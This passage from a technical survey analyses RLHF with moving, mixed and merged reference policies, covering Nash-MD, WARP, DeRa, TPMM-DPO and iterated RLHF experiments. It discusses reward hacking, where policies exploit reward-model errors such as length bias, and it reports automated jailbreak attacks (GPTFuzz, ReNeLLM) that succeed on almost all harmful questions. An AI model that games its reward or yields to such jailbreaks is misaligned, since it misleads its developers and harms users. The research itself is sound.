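The mixture has a further use when preferences don't fit a single reward. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can represent these majority preferences, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work assumes such cycles don't occur.

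In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward with a preference model $P(y \succ y')$, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium gives all three responses equal probability. To keep the policy near $\pi_0$, they add a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for each player in this game, and prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium.

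Their algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), uses the mixture twice: as the reference for the KL penalty and as the opponent whose responses the policy has to beat. In the notation used here, one exactly solved round gives

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = w\log \pi_t(y) + (1-w)\log \pi_0(y) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,P(y \succ \pi_{\text{ref},t}) + \text{constant},$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_{\text{ref},t})$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from the mixture. The weights satisfy $\beta(1-w) = \tau$, so the fixed point derived above has the same penalty as the game.

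The convergence theorem lets both settings change over time, with $\beta_t = \tau(t+2)/2$ and $w_t = t/(t+2)$. The penalty in each round grows and the mixture moves toward the current policy, while $\beta_t(1-w_t)$ stays at $\tau$. After $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)},$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the equilibrium. The guarantee covers the latest policy. Many older algorithms for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing those policies would be impractical for a language model. The theorem assumes exact rounds and a separate probability for every response. With $\tau = 0.008$, the value in the experiments, it would still allow a distance of 12.5 nats after 10,000 rounds.

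A calculation for the three-response cycle shows what the pull toward $\pi_0$ contributes. Let $\pi_0$ give the responses equal probability, and let the policy start slightly off balance. To first order, each round multiplies the size of the imbalance by

$$w\sqrt{1 + \frac{0.0093}{\beta^2}}.$$

With plain resets and the current policy as the opponent, $w = 1$ and the factor exceeds one for any $\beta$. The policy keeps shifting toward whatever beats its most likely response, circling further from the equilibrium. With $\beta = 1$ and $w = 0.99$, the factor is 0.995 and the imbalance slowly shrinks to zero. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.9$, it is 1.25 and the policy again moves away from the equilibrium. Both pairs have the same $\beta(1-w)$ and would lead to the same policy under a fixed reward, but $\beta$ and $w$ matter separately when preferences form a cycle.

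### Mixed and averaged opponents

The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, takes a single gradient step before it recomputes the mixture. For the reason given above, the penalty toward the mixture then has the same gradient as a weaker penalty toward $\pi_0$, and Munos and colleagues use $\pi_0$ directly. Only the opponent is a mixture, so the experiments don't test a mixed reference. The experiments also combine the two models token by token, which differs slightly from the theorem's mixture of whole responses.

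They trained T5 models for 10,000 steps to summarize posts from TL;DR, and had a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. PaLM 2 Large played no part in training, so its judgments can stand in for true quality. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won. In the rows for averaged opponents, the opponent's weights are a moving average of the policy's.

| Opponent during training | Against SFT | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
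|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play, $w = 1$) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Mixture, $w = 0.875$ | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Mixture, $w = 0.75$ | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Mixture, $w = 0.625$ | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Mixture, $w = 0.5$ | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Mixture, $w = 0.25$ | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Initial policy ($w = 0$) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Average, $m = 0.999$ | 97.0% | 46.8% | 44.5% |
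| Average, $m = 0.9995$ | 96.1% | 32.0% | 36.2% |

Mixing a little of the initial policy into the opponent gave the best results, and using mostly the initial policy gave poor ones. But the results don't change smoothly with $w$. Against RLHF, the win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, while the sampling error is only about 2.3 points. Differences between training runs probably explain some of this variation, so the best mixture's lead over self-play may be smaller than it looks.

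The model trained only to beat the initial policy was the worst at doing so. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy exploits errors in the preference model. Such a policy should score well on the preference model used in training, but on that measure this one beat the initial policy in 93.3% of comparisons, compared with 98.1% for self-play. Part of the gap could reflect greater drift, since the measure as they define it subtracts a KL penalty. A weak training signal is at least as plausible a cause, because once the policy wins nearly every comparison, its samples hardly differ in reward and give it little to learn from.

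Training against opponents with averaged weights did no better than self-play, but the averaged model itself, with $m = 0.9995$, beat the final policy from the same run in 65.9% of comparisons.

Munos and colleagues present these runs as an illustration, not as proof that one method is superior. RLHF used a reward model while the other methods used a preference model, and the researchers tuned only the penalty strength and the opponents. The comparison reports win rates but not drift, so it can't place the mixtures on a frontier of win rate against drift.

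### Rescaling and the training path

Under exact optimization, Elastic Reset would have no effect, because the reference stays at $\pi_0$ and each stretch of training ends at a tilt of $1/\beta$ regardless of where it began. Its gains must therefore come from how training proceeds, perhaps because averaging removes scatter or because the value function is already well trained when the policy restarts from the reset. Either effect could bring a run closer to the frontier for proxy reward without making the reward model more accurate.

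With a fixed reward, using a mixed reference has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ to $\beta(1-w)$. It can do more only if each reference is kept for many updates and the rounds end before reaching their optimum. An error left by one round then enters the next reference with weight $w$, the one after that with weight $w^2$, and so on. At $w = 0.9$, about half of the error remains after seven rounds, whereas plain resets keep all of it. If such errors explain the gold-reward gains on TL;DR, a mixed reference might keep part of the benefit while limiting drift. Testing this requires comparing a run that holds each mixture for a few hundred steps with a fixed-reference run at $\beta(1-w)$, using a gold reward model to score both.

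Nash-MD's choice of opponent changes the quantity that the policy maximizes, so even exact training would generally lead to a different policy from RLHF at any $\beta$.

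## Merging policy weights along the training path

Elastic Reset averages one policy over time. A developer can also train several policies from the same starting weights, average their weights, and continue training from the result. Averaging the weights of two networks often produces a useless model, so this approach depends on conditions that fine-tuning usually meets.

### When the average of two networks works

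Suppose one hidden unit in a network responds to dates and another to place names. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. But averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy gives two units that each respond half to dates and half to place names. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to differ in this way. As *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains, averaging their weights typically works only if the networks share the early part of their training, or if someone first reorders the units of one to match the other.

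Fine-tuned copies of one model share all of its pretraining. When every weighted average of two models also performs well, researchers call the models linearly mode connected. *DART* (2023) defines the loss barrier between two models as the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, so connected models have a low barrier. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights very little, so the outputs change almost linearly with them:

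$$f(x, \theta_0 + \delta) \approx f(x, \theta_0) + \delta \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0).$$

Here $f$ gives the model's logits, and the task vector $\delta$ is the change from the starting weights. If the approximation holds for two fine-tuned models, averaging their weights also averages their logits.

Starting from the same weights isn't always enough for merging to work. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned text classifiers on the same tasks and found that they fell into separate clusters, with large loss barriers between them. Tests on specially designed examples showed that each cluster had learned a different strategy for generalizing. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) adds that fine-tuning with a large learning rate can break the linear connection to the starting model. Two RL runs that exploit a reward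 model in different ways might separate in the same way, which would show up as a drop in reward when their weights are averaged equally.

### From several policies to one

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combine three kinds of weight averaging. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, works as follows:

1. Set the starting weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ to those of the SFT model.
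2. Train $M$ policies separately from $\theta_{\text{init}}$, each with an EMA of its own weights as the reference. The runs differ only in the order of their prompts.
3. Merge the $M$ policies by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), one layer at a time.
4. Move the merged weights part of the way back: $\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$. Ramé and colleagues call this linear interpolation towards initialization (LITI).
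5. Use $\theta_\eta$ as the new $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and return to step 2.

After the last iteration, a developer can vary $\eta$ to get models at different levels of drift without further training.

For two policies with task vectors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ at an angle $\Omega$, giving the second a share of $u$, the spherical average is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin((1-u)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin(u\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2.$$

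A linear average would use the weights $1-u$ and $u$ instead. If the task vectors are equally long, the spherical average has the same length as each of them, while the linear average is shorter. Equal shares give the simple relation

$$\delta_{\text{spherical}} = \frac{\delta_{\text{linear}}}{\cos(\Omega/2)}.$$

Within a layer, the two averages therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. At 90°, the spherical average is 1.41 times as long. Step 4 rescales the change, so if every layer had an angle of 90°, a linear average at $\eta = 1$ would give the same model as a spherical one at $\eta = 0.71$. Results from experiments that extended $\eta$ to 2 are largely consistent with this. The two averages performed similarly at low drift, but the spherical one did better at high drift, perhaps because the angles vary between layers.

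To merge more than two policies, Ramé and colleagues merge the first two, then add the others one by one. They say they chose this extension "certainly suboptimally", and it weights the policies unequally. With five task vectors at right angles to each other, the first two each get a weight of 0.54 and the last gets only 0.31.

### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

The argument for merging is that averaging the task vectors preserves the changes common to all the runs and partly cancels the rest. The runs are trained on the same reward, so part of each task vector should be common to them. The rest comes from each run's random samples and prompt order.

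For example, a model with three weights might have the task vectors $\delta_1 = (0.2,\, 0.98,\, 0)$ and $\delta_2 = (0.2,\, 0,\, 0.98)$. The first weight holds the shared change, and each of the other two holds a change specific to one run. The angle between the vectors is about 88°.

| | One policy | Linear average | Spherical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared change | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Run-specific change | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
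| Total length | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

If only the weight change that the policies share raises the reward, the linear average keeps the reward gain and reduces drift. The spherical average increases the reward gain with roughly the same drift. Ramé and colleagues observed nearly this pattern when they merged two policies after 9,000 steps. The spherical average had a higher reward than either policy at slightly higher KL, while the linear average mainly lowered the KL.

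The measured angles also fit the example. Task vectors from separate RL runs were close to 90° apart, while those from supervised fine-tuning are typically 40° to 80° apart. Ramé and colleagues suspect that RL runs diverge more because each policy trains on its own text. The complete weight vectors were almost parallel because fine-tuning changes them so little. Spherically interpolating them therefore gives nearly the same result as linear averaging.

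Averaging can't separate a real improvement from an error in the reward model. Merging dilutes a score-raising trick that only one run learns, but if the reward model consistently rewards something undesirable, every run learns it, and merging preserves or even enlarges that shared change. For example, reward models often score long answers higher. In WARP, responses grew longer as drift increased, and at the same drift the third iteration's responses were longer than the first's.

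Ramé and colleagues reduced this bias by giving the runs different rewards. They trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per unit of length and merged it with one trained without the penalty. The merged policy wrote shorter responses and had a better trade-off between reward and KL. But this method requires knowing about the bias in advance.

*WARM* (Rame, Vieillard et al., 2024) averages reward models instead of policies, which can cancel errors specific to one reward model. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the reward models learned from the same preference data. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about both averaged and ensembled reward models, which reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

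### Gains in training reward at equal drift

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE and a set of conversation prompts. They used $\beta = 0.1$, an EMA mixing weight of $w = 0.01$, two policies per merge and $\eta = 0.3$. They plotted reward against KL from the SFT model.

Before any merging, they compared an EMA reference with a fixed one. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, reward stalled at about −0.62. At $\beta = 0.01$, the run matched the EMA run at low drift, then stalled at −0.46. Without a penalty, drift reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. The EMA run rose above −0.46, with a better trade-off between reward and drift than the unpenalized run. But they don't discuss any fixed penalty between 0 and 0.01, which might have matched the EMA run up to a higher reward.

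Halving $w$ had a similar effect to doubling $\beta$. Each marginally improved the trade-off and slowed training. This agrees with the calculation for exactly solved rounds, where an EMA reference's tilt grows by $w/\beta$ per round.

Merging the policies and then interpolating back gave a higher reward at equal drift than any point along the individual runs. Merging more policies, up to five, further improved the trade-off between reward and drift. Longer training also helped at low drift, provided a smaller $\eta$ then brought the policy back.

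Random movement of the weights offers a simple explanation. Suppose the useful change grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random changes grow with its square root. After 30% of a run, the policy has made 30% of its useful change but has accumulated 55% of the final random change. Interpolating the finished policy back to $\eta = 0.3$ reduces both to 30%, so the interpolated policy has as much useful change as the checkpoint at 30% of the run, with less random change. This explanation is only rough at the distances in these experiments. Under the local approximation Zhang and Ba use for the KL, 9% of the final KL would remain at $\eta = 0.3$, whereas Ramé and colleagues found that KL falls almost linearly with $\eta$.

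Two ablations suggest that independent runs matter. Interpolating a single policy back toward the starting weights helped much less than merging two policies first. Averaging four checkpoints from one run, taken at steps 6,000 to 9,000, didn't help, as one would expect if those checkpoints shared most of their random change. Checkpoint averaging can work in pretraining, though. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the average of the last six pretraining checkpoints of A.X K2, a released language model, as consistently stronger than any single one of them.

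If merging works by cancelling noise, larger batches should provide some of the same benefit. Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the gradient noise, as does linearly averaging two independent runs, and both use the same number of samples. Ramé and colleagues do not report a control with larger batches.

The WARP paper also proves that interpolated policies lie above the straight line from the SFT model to the merged one on the plot of reward against KL. The proof assumes that reward is concave in $\eta$, as it was in the paper's experiments. Even if the assumption holds, the result doesn't distinguish WARP from a change in $\beta$. The exact optima for different fixed values of $\beta$ also lie above such a line, because each additional unit of KL adds less reward.

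### Repeating the procedure

Ramé and colleagues ran five iterations. Each raised both reward and drift, and the trade-off improved every time, with diminishing returns.

Moving back in step 4 doesn't limit total drift. Suppose training and merging add a tilt of $A$ to the starting policy in each iteration. Step 4 keeps a fraction $\eta$ of that tilt, so after $k$ iterations the starting policy has a tilt of $k\eta A$. With $\eta = 0.3$, ten iterations move the start by $3A$. The tilt keeps growing because WARP interpolates toward the start of the current iteration. Always interpolating toward $\pi_0$ would give a finite limit. Ramé and colleagues compare $\eta$ to a learning rate for this outer loop.

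A test of a second iteration is consistent with this comparison. Starting it from $\eta = 0.5$ gave better results at high KL, while starting from $\eta = 0.3$ was better below a KL of 65. Merging the four policies from both versions worked better than either, but took twice the compute.

### The training reward and independent evaluations

All of these trade-off curves measure reward with the same model used to train the policies. Ramé and colleagues chose the largest reward model available, so they had no larger one to use as a gold reward. They acknowledge that their reward model approximates human preferences well only at low KL. The curves are therefore good evidence that WARP optimizes the proxy reward more efficiently, but they can't show whether true quality improved at the same KL.

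An evaluation outside the training reward compared the models' responses to new prompts with those of three open models from Mistral AI. A response earned 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points if it was judged slightly better, better or much better, and lost the same amounts if it was judged slightly worse, worse or much worse. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
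|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| REINFORCE, EMA reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ by merging and interpolation. One iteration of WARP gained 0.05 to 0.07 points over a single run with an EMA reference. Merging seems to have improved the responses as well as the proxy reward. However, the comparison includes no fixed-reference run and doesn't compare models with equal drift. Ramé and colleagues don't name the judge or report error margins.

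After the third iteration, these scores stopped rising even though the trade-off with the training reward kept improving. The later gains in reward may have come partly from errors in the reward model, or the remaining improvements may have been too small to detect.

The third-iteration model also beat Gemma 1.1 on six benchmarks, including GSM8K (66.8 against 55.6), MATH (31.0 against 25.6) and HumanEval (50.0 against 46.9). These results suggest that repeated merging didn't damage general abilities. They don't show how much merging contributed, because Gemma 1.1 was trained with a different algorithm, Sessa and colleagues' J-BOND.

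Later independent evidence is scarce and less favourable. WARP did poorly in Zhang and Ba's search experiments, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

### The extra training compute

The runs in the first iteration took 9,000 steps each, those in the second and third 7,000, and those in the last two 5,000. With two policies per iteration, the totals are:

| | Total training steps | Relative to one run of 9,000 steps |
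|---|---|---|
| One iteration | 18,000 | 2.0 times |
| Three iterations | 46,000 | 5.1 times |
| Five iterations | 66,000 | 7.3 times |

At 128 responses per step, three iterations require about 5.9 million responses, compared with 1.2 million for the single run. The two policies can train in parallel, which halves the waiting time, and the final model needs no more compute to run than any other model of its size. Ramé and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method can turn more compute into better alignment. To show that advantage over a fixed reference, though, they would have to give the fixed-reference runs five times the compute as well, for larger batches, longer training or a finer search over $\beta$.

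### Mixing probabilities without retraining

Interpolation can also take place between the models' probabilities. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces a method called DeRa, which combines the reference and the aligned model while generating text. If the aligned model $\pi_\beta$ is the exact optimum for a fixed reference $\pi_0$ and penalty $\beta$, then

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)^{1-q}\,\pi_\beta(y \mid x)^{q} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{q\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

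This is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/q$. Changing $q$ therefore moves the policy along the exponential tilt without retraining. For example, $q = 0.5$ corresponds to doubling $\beta$, and $q = 2$ to halving it. Developers can use DeRa to find a promising $\beta$ before training a model with it.

In practice, DeRa mixes the logits one token at a time, which only approximates the exact tilt over whole responses. Suppose a response starts with A or B, equally likely under the reference. A is followed by X 10% of the time and Y 90% of the time, while B has only one continuation. Under full alignment, the reward for AX multiplies its probability relative to the other responses by 100. At half strength, the exact tilt produces AX 34% of the time, but mixing token by token produces it 40% of the time. The aligned model's preference for A already reflects the reward for X, and the token-level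 mixture doesn't account for X being a less likely next token at half strength.

In their work on realigning language models, Zhu and colleagues note that DeRa roughly doubles decoding time and memory because both models must run. They avoid this by training a single model to imitate the mixture. Weight interpolation also produces a single model but needs no further training.

DeRa would make a good control for merging methods. A real policy's log-ratio to $\pi_0$ contains both the effect of the reward and accidental changes, and DeRa scales both by $q$. Applied to one fixed-reference run, DeRa shows what rescaling that run can achieve. When a model's logits are nearly linear in its weights, interpolating a single policy's weights toward $\pi_0$ has almost the same effect as DeRa. A merged policy should therefore have to beat the DeRa curve from a well-tuned single run on gold reward at equal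 drift. Ramé and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

*LAPO* (2026) mixes logits during RL itself. It optimizes the mixture of a reference policy and a trainable one, and drops the KL penalty. If the trainable policy has some weight in the mixture and is flexible enough, it can compensate for anything the reference contributes. The reference then affects the training path but not the optimum, so it does not firmly limit drift.

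### Merging within each training step

WARP merges policies after thousands of steps, whereas *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) proposes merging at every step. The "tax" is the loss of general abilities during RLHF. The optimizer first computes its usual change to the weights, $\Delta\theta$, then modifies it to preserve the SFT model's abilities as well as increase the reward.

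A very simple rule of this kind, simpler than the proposed optimizers, shows how merging at every step can act as an anchor. After each update, let the policy move a small fraction $\rho$ of the way back to the SFT weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + (1-\rho)\,(\theta + \Delta\theta - \theta_0).$$

If the update per step $\Delta\theta$ stays constant, the policy stops at a distance of about $\Delta\theta/\rho$ from the fixed weights it is merged with. With $\rho = 0.001$, it would cover that distance in 1,000 steps without merging. Frequent merging with fixed weights works like a fixed penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, it pulls equally hard on all weights, including those that barely affect the output. Comparing it with ordinary RLHF would therefore require retuning $\beta$ here too.

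### A merged reference for iterative DPO

In Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, the merged model serves only as a reference. Their method extends iterative DPO, in which damage from wrong preference labels carries over when one round's policy becomes the next round's reference. Fu and Xue instead average the policies from all rounds so far:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

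The method freezes the old policies and trains only the weights $\alpha_t$, so that the merged model gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. This objective alone tends to put all the weight on one policy, so the method adds a reward for spreading it out, with a strength of 0.1. The final model is the policy from the last round, not the merged model. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) also uses a merged checkpoint in a supporting role, as a teacher for a vision-language agent during RL.

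Fu and Xue trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for three rounds on 12,000 prompts from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. After each round, the policy generated new responses, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, ranked them to form new pairs. Fu and Xue then flipped 10% of the labels. GPT-4.1-nano judged the final responses against those of the SFT model, and UltraRM provided the gold reward.

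| Method | Win rate | Gold reward | Win rate on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 56.8% | 0.613 | 54.2% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.5% | 0.621 | 57.4% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 59.7% | 0.589 | 51.1% |
| Simple average as reference, round 3 | 63.7% | 0.629 | 57.2% |
| Learned average as reference, round 3 | 68.4% | 0.681 | 58.7% |
| rDPO (loss corrected for noisy labels) | 65.9% | 0.664 | 57.9% |

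Iterative DPO got worse in its third round, while both merged references avoided most or all of that decline. A corrected loss without merging did better than the simple average. On a separate win rate adjusted for length, the learned average scored 38.8 and iterative DPO scored 23.4, so longer answers don't explain the advantage.

UltraRM both labelled the new pairs and supplied the gold reward. Gao and colleagues also used a single reward model for both roles. This setup is adequate for measuring how well a policy learns UltraRM's preferences from noisy labels, but it can't reveal errors in UltraRM itself, so the win rates are the more independent measure.

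Including older policies in the reference also keeps it closer to the SFT model. Suppose each round is solved exactly and the average is taken over log-probabilities. Three rounds of iterative DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ then have an effective penalty of 0.033. With a simple average that includes the SFT model, the reward's weight in the policy's log-probabilities is 1, 1.5 and 1.83 times $1/\beta$ after the three rounds, and the final effective penalty is 0.055. By this measure, three rounds with a merged reference move the policy less far from the SFT model than two rounds of iterative DPO. This stronger anchor could explain why the late decline disappeared.

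The results at other noise levels make that explanation less convincing. The table shows win rates after the third round.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Learned average as reference | 70.8% | 68.4% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 46.4% |

A stronger anchor could easily explain the advantage at 70%, because any method that learns more slowly does less damage when most labels are wrong. With correct labels, however, iterative DPO was still improving in its third round, so a stronger anchor alone should have lowered the win rate. The merged reference instead raised it by 6.9 points, which also shows that resistance to noise can't be the only benefit.

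This is evidence that a merged reference can do more than change the penalty, though it comes from one small model. Fu and Xue also chose the strength of the spreading term using the same win rates they report. At zero strength, the weights collapse onto one policy and the win rate was 63.0%. At 0.5, the weights are nearly equal and the win rate was 64.8%. Only values in between gave the large gain, even though the strength affects only a few mixing weights. Fu and Xue don't report drift or vary $\beta$, so we can't tell from their results whether the merged reference gives better text at the same drift.

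## What a moving reference gives up

Penalising distance from a frozen copy of the initial policy helps keep the trained policy near the kind of outputs on which the reward model learned from human comparisons. It also helps preserve behaviour that the reward may not test, such as refusing harmful requests or solving problems outside the training task. When the reference follows the policy, the penalty no longer provides either protection.

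### Drift and the reward model's error

Ackermann and colleagues note that retraining the reward model on new comparisons also keeps it accurate, but a KL penalty toward the initial policy avoids the cost of new labels.

An inequality shows why the penalty helps. Let $e(x,y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. The earlier formula for the distance between a policy and an exponential tilt also holds with $e$ in place of $r$. Since a KL divergence is never negative, for any $c > 0$

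$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{c\,e(x,y)}\right]\right).$$

The last term depends only on the reward model's errors on the initial policy's responses, which developers can check against their preference data. If these errors and the drift are both small, the policy can't gain much by exploiting the reward model. The inequality also holds if the latest reference replaces $\pi_0$, but the last term then depends on errors on that reference's responses. Unless someone has labelled those responses, a small KL to the latest reference puts no known limit on the error.

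Suppose the reward model overrates one in a thousand responses from the initial policy $\pi_0$ and scores the rest correctly. A policy within 0.5 nats of $\pi_0$ can produce overrated responses at most 13% of the time. Resetting the reference to a policy at that limit and allowing another 0.5 nats raises the maximum to 55%, and a second reset raises it to 98%. The logged KL never exceeds 0.5 nats because it is measured from the current reference, not from $\pi_0$.

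These are worst cases. A policy can also drift a long way by changing its wording, without exploiting any error, and in Ackermann and colleagues' run with resets, the reward model's error fell late in each long round. A reset removes a guarantee without itself making the reward model wrong, so developers have to measure the error or collect new labels to know whether the reward is still valid.

### New preferences and new starting points

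Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much new labels help and whether the policy should continue from where it stopped. They repeated the full RLHF cycle four times on instructions from AlpacaFarm, with a gold-reward design like that of Coste and colleagues. In each cycle:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.
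2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs.
3. A new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, learned from the labels.
4. PPO trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

The policy could start each cycle from the SFT model, from the last policy, or from an interpolation between the last policy and that policy's starting weights. WARP uses the same interpolation after merging. Most configurations had eight random seeds.

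To isolate the effect of new preferences, Wolf and colleagues started every cycle from the SFT model. In the first cycle, gold reward collapsed beyond a drift of about 200 nats and became negative, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high drift. This was true even when they trained the reward model only on the newest labels, which gave it no more labels than in the first cycle. The policy's starting weights and penalty were also the same, so the gain must come from labelling the responses of a policy that had already been trained.

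Keeping the labels from all cycles worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth cycle, this gave the reward model four times as many labels as using only the newest ones. Mixing old and new labels while keeping the total fixed was only slightly better than using the newest alone, so most of the improvement probably came from having more labels.

Moving the starting point had the opposite effect. When the reward model was trained on an equal sample of labels from each cycle, policies that restarted from the SFT model improved in every cycle. Policies that continued from the previous cycle's policy overoptimized again in the second cycle, and their mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Interpolated policies recovered on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not. Neither continuing nor interpolating gave a better tradeoff between gold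 reward and drift than restarting from the SFT model with a reward model trained on all the labels.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, the variety in a policy's output. This is plausible, because once a policy rarely samples good responses, the reward model has few to reinforce, even if it has since become accurate. The explanation also suggests that continuing from the last policy would do better if each cycle stopped before gold reward fell. Interpolation worked much better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it could catch up with restarting after more cycles.

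These results are better evidence about starting weights than about the reference. With interpolation, the reference moved to the new starting point, so the two changed together. But the penalty strength was only 0.0001, so the choice of reference can hardly have mattered. At 200 nats from the reference, the penalty subtracts 0.02 from the reward, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the difference between a 50% and a 50.5% preference.

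Wolf and colleagues' results are still a warning for reference resets, which also continue from the latest weights and usually add no labels. The successful TL;DR runs used penalties of 0.2 to 0.4, which may have kept each round from going far enough to do lasting damage. Testing this would require repeating Wolf and colleagues' experiment with a strong penalty, measured from $\pi_0$ in some runs and from the latest starting point in others.

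Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores on the policy's responses, after scaling both to the same mean and variance. The gap narrowed as the responses became more like those in the labelled data, then widened again at higher drift in every cycle. This fits the idea that a reward model is valid in a region around its data. But two reward models can have identical score distributions and still disagree about which responses are better.

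### General ability, jailbreaks and diversity

In the appendices to their work on offline preference optimization, Gorbatovski and colleagues report some of the few direct measurements of the behaviour models retain under moving references. They tested their Llama 3 models on MixEval, which mixes questions from established benchmarks. The average scores of fixed- and moving-reference models differed by less than one point, and every trained model scored higher than its starting model.

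The averages hide large differences on single benchmarks. On MATH, ten of the twelve moving-reference models scored below their fixed-reference counterparts, one of them by 18.8 points. On GSM8K, which also tests mathematics, nine of the twelve scored higher. If moving the reference damaged mathematical ability in general, both scores should have fallen. Some of the benchmark subsets also seem to be tiny. Scores on GPQA and WinoGrande are always 0, 25 or 50, as they would be with four questions each.

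To test safety, Gorbatovski and colleagues used two automated attacks that try to make a model answer harmful requests. GPTFuzz rewrites known jailbreak templates, and its best single template succeeded on 97% to 99% of questions with fixed references and 94% to 99% with moving ones. ReNeLLM succeeded on every question with every model. With success rates this high, the tests can't show whether one method preserves refusals better than another. The researchers don't report results for the starting models, so it is unclear whether training removed any resistance.

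GPT-4's harmlessness grades for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model are more informative. With the better settings, TR-DPO was significantly more likely than DPO to get the higher grade. At least in these runs, moving the reference did not make responses more harmful. But the Pythia model was trained on preferences about harmlessness, so the training objective protected this behaviour. It would not do so for a policy trained only to solve mathematics problems.

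They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which rises when a model's responses overlap more with each other. Lowering $\beta$ made responses less diverse whether the reference was fixed or moving. At equal diversity, the moving-reference models received higher grades, much as they did at equal KL.

All of these were short offline runs, with a single pass through the preference data. There is less evidence from long RL runs with repeated resets. NVIDIA, for example, reported gains in mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, but it trained the model on the same kinds of task, so these gains can't show whether the model lost other abilities.

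### A frozen reference for old skills

Researchers at Nanyang Technological University and the Chinese technology company Meituan studied forgetting more directly in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They first trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with RL, then on general chat with a learned reward. The reference was a frozen copy of the model after mathematics training. During chat training, they applied the penalty only to a set of saved mathematics prompts, so it did not constrain the chat responses.

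Their method, CoKL, also changes what the penalty compares. Let $Z$ be the policy's probability of answering correctly, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be the policy restricted to correct and incorrect answers. The forward KL from the reference splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, Z) + Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi^+) + (1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^- \,\|\, \pi^-).$$

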